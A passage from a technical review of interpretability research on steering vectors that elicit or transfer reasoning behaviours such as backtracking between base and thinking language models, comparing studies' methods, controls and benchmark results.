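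### Two vectors from the same text

The distilled model answered 300 questions in 10 categories, and GPT-4o labelled the sentences where it backtracked. The researchers then ran both models on these answers and recorded the residual stream at layer 10 of 32. For each model, they computed a difference-of-means vector by subtracting the mean activation over the full dataset from the mean activation shortly before backtracking. They took the latter from about 13 to 8 tokens before each backtracking sentence, which is usually the start of the previous sentence. The model has not yet written "Wait" at that point, so the vector can't simply record the word. Vectors from this window also steered the distilled model better than vectors from the backtracking itself.

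The two vectors' cosine similarity of about 0.74 is far above chance. Each vector contains 4,096 numbers, and for two random vectors of that length the typical size of the cosine is about 1/√4096, or 0.016. Some similarity was to be expected between a model and its fine-tuned version. The steering results are more surprising:

| Source of the vector | Steered model | Does it backtrack more? |
|---|---|---|
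| Base model | Distilled model | Yes |
| Distilled model | Distilled model | Yes, about as much |
| Base model | Base model | No |
| Distilled model | Base model | No |

Ward and colleagues measured backtracking as the share of words that are "wait" or "hmm". They plot these rates without listing exact figures, but report that the base model never backtracked, even with the vector from the distilled model. The distilled model itself backtracks in fewer than 2% of sentences on average.

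Counting words such as "wait" can overstate the effect in the distilled model. GPT-4o classified 63% of sentences containing "wait" as backtracking without steering, but only 48% at the two highest steering strengths in the comparison. But the researchers themselves judged about 83% of the sentences with these words to be real backtracking, and found that GPT-4o had sometimes labelled such sentences as expressing uncertainty instead.

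The count could miss real backtracking in the base model. Llama-3.1-8B might write "That can't be right" and start again without using either of the counted words. The result therefore shows that the vectors don't make the base model mark a change of approach with those words, as the distilled model does. It is slightly weaker evidence that the vectors never make the base model change approach.

### Does the vector just make "Wait" more likely?

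Ward and colleagues tried five other interventions on the distilled model, including random noise and vectors for deduction and for setting up the problem. The backtracking vector produced "Wait" far more often than any of them. Noise also had a small effect, perhaps because it causes more mistakes, which the model then detects.

They also checked whether the vector directly raises the score of "Wait". A transformer multiplies its final residual stream by a matrix W_U to get a score for every token, so W_U**v** is the vector's direct contribution to the scores, leaving aside the last rescaling step. For base-model vectors from early and middle layers, this contribution did not favour tokens containing "wait" or "but". Some vectors from later layers did favour them, but steered less well.

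The layer-10 vector must therefore act through the later layers, whose weights fine-tuning changed. Ward and colleagues conclude that the base model already represents something relevant to backtracking, and that fine-tuning repurposes this representation to trigger backtracking.

The direction is only part of the mechanism, though. It is active through much of the distilled model's text, including many passages without backtracking, and the model sometimes backtracks where it is inactive. Steering also works only at moderate strengths, not small ones. The researchers suspect that several such signals together cause backtracking. They tested only this pair of models.

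### What might the direction represent?

In a summary on the forum LessWrong, Ward, Lin and colleagues write that they tested whether the direction represents something like uncertainty but got no conclusive result. A later study by Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, makes this idea more plausible. They had three thinking models with 32 billion weights rate their confidence from 0 to 9 after each proposed answer, then subtracted the average activation at low ratings from the average at high ratings.

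In R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, adding this confidence direction lowered the probability of a backtracking word as the next token by 34 percentage points, and subtracting it raised it by 40. A direction computed from the difference between final and earlier answer proposals had similar effects (38 and 43 points). But switching from subtracting to adding this second direction moved the confidence rating by only 0.6 points, compared with 6.1 for the confidence direction.

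Low confidence may therefore be one of the signals that lead a thinking model to backtrack. Researchers could look for the same direction in a base model, since a base model can also complete a sentence about its confidence. If the direction were there but had no effect on backtracking, that would match the pattern in Llama-3.1-8B.

Labels like "confidence" need careful controls, because a direction can reflect some other difference between the compared texts. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-14B, with its thinking mode off, 250 problems from each of three benchmarks meant to test deduction, induction and abduction (finding the best explanation). A linear probe (a simple classifier that reads activations) identified the kind of reasoning with 100% accuracy at layer 32 of 40.

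However, each kind of reasoning came from a different benchmark, so the probe may have detected the format or subject matter instead. Sahoo and colleagues removed everything from the activations that a linear model could predict from the benchmark, the number of answer options and the response length. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, roughly chance.

Their conclusion that the probe detects only format goes too far. Each benchmark represented exactly one kind of reasoning, so removing information about the benchmark also removed information about the reasoning. Accuracy would have fallen to chance whatever the probe had detected. They acknowledge that the procedure may remove genuine signal. The experiment is better evidence that comparing different benchmarks can't separate reasoning from format.

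Their steering test included a useful control, 20 random directions of the same length as the targeted one. The targeted direction corrected 40.0% of problems that the model had got wrong, and the random directions corrected 31.7% on average. If five of the 20 did at least as well as the targeted direction, the reported p-value follows:

p = (5 + 1) / (20 + 1) ≈ 0.286

There were at most 15 problems, so the difference amounts to about one problem. The test could easily have missed a real effect.

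This criticism applies less to the backtracking vectors, because Ward and colleagues compared passages from one model's answers to the same set of questions. The vectors could still reflect wording that often comes before backtracking, such as a sentence that states a result. But a vector that reflected only wording would be unlikely to make the distilled model backtrack more.

### Why the central study can find what this one did not

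In the October 2025 version of the central study, Venhoff and colleagues write that base models can perform each reasoning behaviour with the right steering vector. This seems to contradict the backtracking result, but the two studies computed their vectors differently.

Averaging finds a direction that is active before backtracking, whether or not the base model responds to it. Optimisation searches for a direction to which the base model does respond. Suppose that the residual stream has two numbers, one for "something looks wrong" and one that later layers turn into the word "Wait". The later layers compute the score of "Wait" as follows:

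base model: 0 × first number + 1 × second number

distilled model: 1 × first number + 1 × second number

Both models detect problems, so averaging activations from before the backtracking might give **v** = (2, 0) in each. Adding **v** raises the score of "Wait" by 2 in the distilled model but does not change it in the base model. Only the second number affects the score in the base model, so gradient descent there would instead find a vector like (0, 1), which does raise it.

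In this example, the base model has a signal for when to backtrack but doesn't backtrack in response to it, and distillation adds that response. This is almost the reverse of the claim in the central study's title that base models know how to reason and thinking models learn when. The optimised vector doesn't show which account is right, since it may produce the word "Wait" without a useful correction after it.

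Another difference is that Ward and colleagues counted instances of one behaviour, while the central study measured accuracy with a whole set of vectors. A hybrid can become more accurate by calculating or breaking problems down more often, even if it never backtracks. For instance, the ORZ-32B hybrid made its large gain on MATH500 without a checking vector.

For the one pair that both studies tested, the 2026 version's results agree fairly well with those of the backtracking study. Vectors from R1-Distill-Llama-8B changed Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 45.6% to 44.0% on GSM8K, from 32.3% to 33.1% on MATH500, and from 30.2% to 26.6% on 1,000 other MATH problems. This pair's large GSM8K gain in the October 2025 version could have come from the bias vector, the search over candidate tokens, or steps other than backtracking.

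Timing is a weaker explanation for the difference. Ward and colleagues added their vector at a fixed strength, without using a thinking model to determine when to apply it. But the same method worked in the distilled model, and their measure counted certain words whether or not they appeared at a useful point. Better timing might make backtracking more helpful, but poor timing probably doesn't explain why the base model never backtracked.

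One could test the main explanation by optimising a vector in Llama-3.1-8B on the sentences that GPT-4o labelled as backtracking. If the optimised vector made the base model backtrack but the averaged vector from the same answers did not, the method of computing the vector would explain the difference. Human readers should judge the output, because the optimisation would directly reward words such as "Wait".

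### Transfer between less closely related models

A vector from Llama-3.1-8B can be added unchanged to its distilled version's activations, but less closely related models need a mapping between their activations. If steering then fails, the mapping may have lost the relevant direction, the receiving model may not respond to it, or the direction may never have controlled the behaviour in the source model.

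The backtracking study largely rules out a mapping failure, because even the base model's own vector, which needed no mapping, did not make the model backtrack. The remaining explanation is that the base model has no backtracking response to this direction.

Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026), in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, tried to transfer six behaviours from R1-Distill-Qwen-7B to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They computed a direction for each behaviour at layer 13 and mapped it by matching the two models' activations on paired tokens. Before steering, they checked whether each mapped direction tracked the same behaviour in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's own answers to programming problems:

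| Behaviour | Correlation with its rate in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|
| Shifting strategy | 0.031 |
| Monitoring uncertainty | −0.002 |
| Self-correction | 0.004 |
| Verification | −0.019 |
| Restating the problem | −0.053 |
| Breaking the problem into subgoals | 0.160 |

Only the direction for subgoals had a noticeable positive correlation, and it also correlated with problem difficulty (0.132). The researchers then steered with four of the directions at nine strengths. Accuracy, answer length and behaviour rates did not rise or fall steadily with steering strength.

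The near-zero correlations suggest that the mapping failed before steering began. If the mapping had preserved the verification direction, that direction should have been more active in answers with more verification. Gjølbye and colleagues report no test of whether these directions control the behaviours in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. They did steer that model with a direction that predicts problem difficulty, and it had no more effect than random directions, so a direction that predicts a property doesn't necessarily control it.

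They conclude that behaviour directions from one model do not work as controls in another. One pair of models and one mapping method are too little evidence for such a general claim. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is also instruction-tuned, so even a clean failure would be weak evidence about base models.

A mapping can also fit well and still be useless for steering. Zhang and Xin (2026), in *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, trained a linear map from Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M, two base models in the same family. The mapped activations had an average cosine similarity of about 0.97 with the larger model's own. The researchers then inserted them while Pythia-410M answered 396 questions that require combining several facts:

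| Change to Pythia-410M's residual stream | Responses containing the correct answer |
|---|---|
| None | 8.8% |
| Its own activations, reinserted | 8.8% |
| Mapped activations, added at low strength | 9.3% |
| Mapped activations, partly replacing its own | 4.9% |
| Mapped activations, rescaled and fully replacing its own | 0.8% |
| Random vectors of normal length, fully replacing its own | 0.0% |

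Reinserting the model's own activations did no harm, so the method of insertion works. The damage must come from errors in the mapped activations. A cosine similarity of 0.97 sounds nearly perfect, but it leaves an error at right angles to the true direction of

√(1 − 0.97²) ≈ 0.24

or about 24% of the vector's length. The half-point gain from adding the activations at low strength is well within chance.

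This negative result has little bearing on backtracking, because Zhang and Xin transferred the model's whole state rather than a direction for one behaviour. The smaller model had read the same prompt as the larger one, so it probably had little to contribute. The larger model answered only 8.8% of questions correctly before the transfer, so it may also have been too weak to benefit.

### A transfer that worked

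*VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) transferred a steering direction that makes a model doubt itself less. Vitenko derived the direction from Qwen3-1.7B using two other models, one that describes an activation in words and one that reconstructs an activation from a description. Vitenko took 35 points in a single solution where Qwen3-1.7B was about to write a word such as "Wait" or "But", and edited the description at each point to predict that the solution would continue. The steering direction is the average change this made to the reconstructed activation.

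To use it in larger Qwen3 models, Vitenko ran the same text through both models and fitted a linear map between their activations at about 46,700 positions. The hook that steers the model adds the mapped direction at paragraph breaks, with a strength tuned separately for each model. These are the results on 400 MATH problems:

| Model | Tokens saved | Tokens saved with a mapped random direction | Change in accuracy |
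|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B (source) | 30.2% | not applicable | −2.1 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 31.9% | −6.6% | −0.1 points |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 30.2% | −7.2% | −0.6 points |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 35.1% | −3.5% (on other problems) | −0.8 points |

Random directions made the answers longer, so the mapping or the disturbance alone can't explain the savings. In the 8B model, the mapped direction saved more tokens than a difference-of-means direction from that model's own activations (31.9% against 26.7%). A mapping can therefore preserve a useful behaviour direction, at least within one family of models.

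But all four are thinking models that already express doubt often, so the direction only had to suppress an existing behaviour, whereas making a base model backtrack requires adding one. In Qwen3-1.7B, subtracting the direction at low strength nearly doubled the number of paragraphs expressing doubt, from 28.7 to 53.2 per answer. Vitenko built a second direction to add doubt, using descriptions edited to predict a double-check, but it produced no clear increase, even in a model that already expresses doubt often.

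The natural next test is to subtract Vitenko's direction in the base version of Qwen3-1.7B. The direction already increases doubt in the thinking version, and the two models should have similar coordinates. If the base model still expressed no doubt, the more likely explanation would be that it lacks the response, rather than that the direction mapped badly between the models.

Getting a base model to write "Wait" more often would not necessarily make it much more accurate, because it would also have to make the right corrections. Vitenko examined 43,539 stretches of doubt in 1,000 of Qwen3-1.7B's answers to MATH problems and asked for the model's current answer before and after each one. Only 1.8% changed a wrong answer into a correct one, while 1.2% did the reverse. Some doubt is probably valuable, because suppressing it lowered accuracy on 128 competition problems by 3 to 7 points across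 the four models.

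## Can a fixed vector raise a base model's accuracy with no thinking model running?

In the central study, the thinking model reads every token the hybrid writes, so it is hard to tell how much of a gain comes from the base model. Other researchers have changed a model's activations or weights without running a second language model during generation. Some never used a thinking model, even to train the vectors.

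### Vectors trained by reinforcement learning

*Small Vectors, Big Effects* adds a separate vector to each layer's output, starts all the vectors at zero and freezes the model's weights. For each update, the model writes 16 answers to each of 128 mathematics problems, and a program checks the final answers. The update then makes the correct answers more likely, as in ordinary RL, but changes only the vectors.

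Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model specialised in mathematics, has 28 layers and a residual stream of 3,584 numbers. That makes 28 × 3,584 = 100,352 trainable numbers, or about 0.001% of the model's weights. These are its scores when it samples its answers at random from its own probabilities:

| Benchmark | No vectors | Trained vectors | Full RL training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 37.7% | 79.8% | 79.6% |
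| AMC 2023 | 25.0% | 63.3% | 64.2% |
| AIME 2024 | 10.0% | 18.9% | 30.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 2.2% | 17.8% | 13.3% |
| Minerva | 8.3% | 35.8% | 37.3% |
| OlympiadBench | 10.2% | 42.8% | 41.7% |
| Reported average | 14.3% | 42.9% | 43.8% |

On average, the vectors recovered 97% of the gain from training all the weights. The AIME results differ more, but each AIME set has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points.

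Part of this gain comes from making the model less random. Under greedy decoding, where the model always writes its most probable token, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scores 52.2% on MATH500 without vectors and 79.1% with them, a gain of 26.9 points instead of 42.1. The effect is stronger in the other model the researchers tested, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Full RL training raised its sampled score on MATH500 by 23.0 points (from 34.6% to 57.6%, which the vectors matched) but its greedy score by only 5.2 points. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is also instruction-tuned, although the researchers call both models base models.

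For general-purpose base models, the better source is the same group's earlier study. Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025), in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, trained vectors in the same way and tested them on the benchmark they had trained on:

| Base model and benchmark | No vectors | Trained vectors | Full RL training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | 0.6% | 73.8% | 78.9% |
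| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 1.1% | 70.4% | 76.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MATH500 | 1.5% | 51.4% | 44.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH500 | 0.8% | 22.1% | 27.4% |

Qwen2.5-1.5B's score of 0.6% on grade-school problems is a poor measure of its ability, because the reward counts a correct answer as wrong unless it is in a marked box. RL quickly teaches a model to use the box. For comparison, the 2026 version of the central study measured Llama-3.1-8B without steering at 45.6% on GSM8K and 32.3% on MATH500. The 70.4% with the vectors on GSM8K is far above that baseline, so they probably did more than fix the format. The 22.1% on MATH500 is below the baseline, so the whole gain there could come from formatting.

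These results bear on the claim that thinking models learn when to reason. The trained vectors act at every token with a fixed strength, and nothing outside the model selects a position or category. If this is enough to recover most of the gain from RL, the timing must come from the base model itself. This suggests that a base model may need less help with timing than the hybrid gives it. The central study's finding that its category vectors fail at random positions is consistent with this, since the researchers trained those vectors for particular positions.

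### Why "To" and "Step" raise accuracy

The researchers also trained single vectors, one layer at a time. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the best single vector, at layer 16, reached an average accuracy of 40.1%, close to the 42.9% reached with all 28 vectors together. The vector at the last layer reached 29.4% and still provided about half of the gain from full RL training.

A vector added at the last layer is the easiest to interpret because no later layer processes it, so it only raises the scores of some tokens and lowers those of others. The researchers compared the vector with every token's direction and found that it was closest to "To" (cosine similarity 0.37). When they measured how the vector changed the model's probabilities on 1,000 problems, the largest increases were for "To" as the first token of the answer.

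So they removed the vector and put "To" at the end of each prompt. The unsteered model's average accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points with both sampling and greedy decoding. This is about three quarters of the last-layer vector's gain and a little over a third of the gain from full RL training. Zhang and colleagues found nearly the same share of the RL gain, 35%, when they made a different base model start its responses with "Alright".

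The prompt already asked the model to reason step by step, so the added word did more than supply that instruction. An answer that starts with "To" probably continues with something like "To find the total, we first…", which commits the model to an explanation. The first token is easy to change and affects every token after it, so without "To" the model may begin in a way that leads to a worse answer.

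In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the last-layer vector mainly promotes "Step" as the first token. It raised the average score by only three points with sampling and hardly at all with greedy decoding. Adding "Step" to the prompt worked better than the vector under greedy decoding. The researchers suggest that the vector stays active after the first token and so disturbs the rest of the answer.

The trained vectors do more than choose an opening word. The vector at the second-to-last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 36.9%, and besides "To" it promotes words such as "calculations", line breaks and the marks that begin Python comments. Vectors at the middle layers do better, but no one has explained their effect as clearly. Sinii and colleagues tried to interpret vectors at several depths of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by listing the tokens closest to them. Near the last layer they found plausible connectives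 such as "because" and "therefore". At layer 2 they found programming terms and names of people and places. They link the names to the GSM8K problems used in training, which often contain them. But many later layers process a vector added this early, so the tokens closest to it may reveal little about its effect.

### Transfer between base, instruct and math versions

Qwen2.5-7B comes in a base version, an instruction-tuned version and a math version, all with the same number of layers and the same size of residual stream. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* tests what happens when vectors trained in one version go into another. These are the averages over the six benchmarks:

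| Model receiving the vectors | No vectors | Vectors from base | Vectors from instruct | Vectors from math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (base) | 12.0% | 36.4% (own) | 20.8% | 30.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 35.8% | 37.5% | 38.9% (own) | 34.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 14.3% | 23.4% | 15.8% | 42.8% (own) |

The base model got 74% of its possible gain from the math model's vectors, but only 36% from the instruct model's. The math model got 32% of its possible gain from the base model's vectors and 5% from the instruct model's. The instruct model is a poor test of transfer because its own vectors raised its accuracy by only three points, so the math vectors' "negative transfer" of −34% is a loss of one point.

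At 1.5 billion weights, the base model's vectors worked 94% as well in the instruct model as the instruct model's own vectors did. Every other transfer at that size worked 21% to 38% as well as the receiving model's own vectors. So most transfers help, but usually much less than training new vectors in the receiving model would.

The Llama results depend heavily on the prompt. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct used the same prompt template as the base model, the base model's vectors raised its average from 3.3% to 17.0%, or 74% of the possible gain. With the template from the main experiments, the instruct model scored 11.8% without the vectors and 11.7% with them. The vectors may therefore have helped mostly by compensating for a template that suited the instruct model poorly.

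None of these transfers involves a typical thinking model. The math and instruct versions do not write long chains of reasoning, and each set of vectors was trained with RL in its own model.

### Vectors distilled from a teacher that then leaves

Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026) come closer to the central study in *Learning to Steer, Steering to See* because they use a teacher, though only during training. They trained a model with RL to serve as the teacher, then froze the original model and trained one fixed vector at each of several layers so that the original would predict what the teacher would write. In Qwen3-4B, they added vectors at 16 layers, with 40,960 numbers in total. Running without the teacher, the steered model recovered over 85% of the teacher's gain on most tasks.

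With teachers that were not RL-trained versions of the student, the vectors did much worse and sometimes made the student collapse. The 2026 version of the central study found the same contrast, but this work did not use categories, disagreement positions or a hybrid. According to the researchers, a fixed vector can supply the correction when teacher and student are close, because roughly the same correction works everywhere, but the correction has to vary with the text when the two are far apart.

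In their comparison of training methods, fixed vectors, LoRA and full fine-tuning performed about equally well with a close teacher. With a distant teacher, full fine-tuning did best, followed by LoRA and then the vectors. This fits the idea that vectors are too weak for distilled models, although training more weights may also have taught the student skills it lacked.

Fixed vectors also failed near the output. Performance there improved when the researchers let the vector's strength depend on the residual stream at each token, much as the coefficient network does in the central study's 2026 version.

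The main limitation is that none of the students was a base model. They were DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, which are already thinking models, and Qwen3 models with the thinking mode off, and all had extensive training after pretraining. So the study shows how compactly vectors can store the gain from a further round of RL, but not that a base model can reach the level of its thinking counterpart.

The improvement also doesn't depend on a single "reasoning direction." On a science benchmark, the first set of vectors brought DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B to 67.5% accuracy. The researchers then trained seven more sets, each at right angles to all the earlier ones, and the last still reached 62.0%.

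### Amplifying neurons after "wait"

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Control for Efficiently Eliciting Long Chain-of-thought Ability of Language Models*, used a distilled model's text only to choose which of the base model's neurons to change. They collected 160 pairs of answers to MATH training problems. One answer in each pair was long, correct and reflective, and the other was short, wrong and unreflective. They ran both answers through the base model and picked the 150 neurons whose activations differed most. Most such neurons were in the last few layers.

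During generation, the base model runs alone. Whenever a sentence contains at least five digits, the program inserts "wait" at the start of the next one, then pauses this rule for four sentences. It also multiplies the chosen neurons' activations by a factor that fades with the distance *t* from "wait":

factor = 1 + 4 × (0.17 − 0.033 log(*t* − 0.997))

With a natural logarithm, this is about 2.4 one token after "wait", 1.4 after ten tokens and 1.07 after a hundred. Strictly speaking, this isn't a fixed vector, because the change depends on what the neurons were already doing. The results on MATH500 were:

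| Base model | Unchanged | "Wait" inserted | "Wait" and amplified neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.2% | 66.0% | 72.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 68.0% | 64.0% | 76.0% |

Inserting "wait" alone made both models less accurate, which matches what Zhang and colleagues found when they forced a base model to write it. Amplifying the neurons more than made up for the loss. The 2.8-point gain for Qwen2.5-7B is about one standard error, so it could be due to chance, but the math model's eight-point gain is less likely to be. Zhao and colleagues did not amplify 150 random neurons as a control, so it is unclear how much the choice of neurons matters.

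### Optimising the hidden state at each token

Wang, Ma and Xu (2026) argue in *Eliciting Chain-of-Thought in Base LLMs via Gradient-Based Representation Optimization* that a fixed vector is too rigid, so they compute a new shift at each token. They sampled answers to GSM8K training problems from the base model Mistral-7B and had GPT-4 sort them by whether they contained reasoning steps. They used 2,000 pairs to train a small classifier *f*, which reads a hidden state **h** (the model's activation at one layer and position) and estimates the probability that it belongs to an answer with reasoning.

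If the estimate is below 0.5 during generation, the method searches for a better state near the original one, **h**₀, by increasing

log *f*(**h**) − (λ/2)‖**h** − **h**₀‖²

The first term pulls the state toward reasoning, and the second keeps it close to its original value so that the text stays fluent. The search takes up to 200 small steps and stops when the classifier's estimate passes 0.9. The method uses no thinking model at any stage, but it needs the classifiers at run time.

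The researchers compared this with three ways of computing a fixed vector from the same kinds of answers. The best of the three on GSM8K was always the weight vector of a logistic regression, a simple classifier:

| Base model | Unsteered | Best fixed vector | Optimised hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 11.3% | 15.9% | 18.2% |
| Gemma-7B | 21.6% | 26.8% | 28.8% |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 49.3% | 50.9% | 51.3% |
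| Phi-1.5 | 5.7% | 6.5% | 6.7% |

Fixed vectors therefore gave Mistral and Gemma about two thirds of the improvement or more, at a fraction of the computation. They might have done better still with some tuning. Wang and colleagues used all of them at strength 1, although a separate test showed the logistic-regression vector improving up to a strength of about 2. (It remained behind the optimised states even at its best, and at higher strengths the text fell apart.)

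The largest gain was on MultiArith, another set of arithmetic problems, where Gemma-7B rose from 30.6% to 45.1%, while the best fixed vector reached 39.7%. Gains outside mathematics were small. On two benchmarks with yes-or-no questions, Mistral went from 50.6% to 52.0% and from 48.8% to 50.9%, about what guessing would give.

The researchers did not test the base models with an instruction to think step by step, which would have been an easy and important comparison. The prompt contains only the question and a cue for the answer. In the central study, Qwen2.5-32B scored 23 points higher on GSM8K with such an instruction than with a bare prompt, so the instruction alone might well have beaten every method in the table.

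### Small gains need random vectors

Any disturbance can change how a weak model formats its answers, so a gain in accuracy is weak evidence unless random vectors of the same length fail to produce it. An informal experiment from 2025 illustrates the problem. It subtracted a small Llama-3.2 model's average activation on memorisation questions from its average on reasoning questions, then added the difference during generation. The write-up reported that steering at layer 6 beat the instruction-tuned version of the model on MMLU-Pro and nearly matched a model fine-tuned to reason like DeepSeek-R1, and it presented steering as a possible substitute for expensive training.

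However, the stronger model scored only 23% on a test where most questions have ten options. At that level, a vector could add several points by making the model name an option more often. The experiment included no random vectors for comparison, a limitation noted in its write-up, and used only one benchmark. It is a reasonable pilot but provides no evidence that the vector improves reasoning.

Wang and Lei (2026), in *Knowledge Vector of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, report a smaller effect in an instruction-tuned model. They trained linear probes to separate successful from failed reasoning and used the probes' weights as steering vectors. On GSM8K, a vector for deduction raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy from 76.3% to 79.4%. Vectors for induction and abduction helped almost as much (78.3% and 78.6%), so the benefit seems to depend little on the kind of reasoning.

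### Adding a difference of weights

One can also transfer reasoning by subtracting weights instead of activations. Zbeeb, Hammoud and Ghanem (2025), in *Reasoning Vectors*, took two versions of the same Qwen2.5 model, one trained on GSM8K with SFT and one with RL. They subtracted every weight of the first from the corresponding weight of the second and added the result to Qwen2.5-Instruct:

new weights = Instruct weights + (RL weights − SFT weights)

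The idea is that knowledge of the training problems is in both versions and cancels, which leaves what RL added. The new model runs alone and costs no more than the old one. These are the GSM8K results:

| Model | Instruct | With the weight difference | Also told to think step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45.1% | 47.7% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.3% | 58.9% | 60.3% |

The smaller model's headline gain of 4.9 points includes the effect of the extra instruction. Zbeeb and colleagues don't report how the unmodified Instruct models do with the same instruction, so only the 2.6 points in the middle column clearly come from the weight difference. That gain is about 1.3 standard errors on the full GSM8K test, and each result comes from a single run. Subtracting the weight difference instead lowered the score to 33.4%, a much larger effect. But damaging a model is easier than improving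 it, and a random weight change of the same size might have done as much harm.

A steering vector contains only a few thousand numbers, so its success suggests that the base model already had the skills. The weight difference changes all 1.5 or 7 billion weights and could add new skills, so even a large gain from it would be weaker evidence that the base model already had them.

### Comparing the methods

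The gains from these studies can't be ranked against each other, because the studies disagree widely about the same models before any change. These are MATH500 scores for two unmodified base models:

| Study | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| *Small Vectors, Big Effects* | 1.2% | 30.0% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 15.6% | 69.2% |
| Akgül and colleagues | 29.8% | 58.6% |

Prompts, answer formats and the choice between sampling and greedy decoding probably explain most of this. A method that starts from 1.2% can gain 50 points partly by fixing the format, while one that starts from 69.2% has to solve harder problems to improve. But RL-trained vectors brought Qwen2.5-1.5B to 56.8%, well above the highest of its three starting scores, so formatting alone is unlikely to explain that result.

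The GSM8K scores have the same problem. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scores 55.3% in the weight-difference study, while Sinii and colleagues got 73.8% from a steered base model with only 1.5 billion parameters. The lower score is more likely due to the test conditions than to the larger model's ability.

| Study | Source of the change | Needed at run time | What is trained | Largest gain on GSM8K or MATH500 |
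|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sinii and colleagues; *Small Vectors, Big Effects* | Rewards for the model's own correct answers | One model | One vector per layer | GSM8K: 0.6% to 73.8% (format inflates it) |
| Cai and colleagues | An RL-trained version of the same model | One model | One vector at each of several layers | Over 85% of the teacher's gain on most tasks |
| Zhao and colleagues | Text from a distilled model, used to choose neurons | One model, with inserted "wait" | Nothing, apart from fitting a curve | MATH500: 68.0% to 76.0% |
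| Wang and colleagues | Mistral-7B's answers, sorted by GPT-4 | One model and small classifiers | The classifiers | GSM8K: 21.6% to 28.8% |
| Wang and Lei | Successful and failed reasoning by the same model | One model | Linear probes | GSM8K: 76.3% to 79.4% |
| Zbeeb and colleagues | Weights of an RL-trained model minus those of an SFT model | One model | Nothing new | GSM8K: 55.3% to 60.3% (with an extra instruction) |
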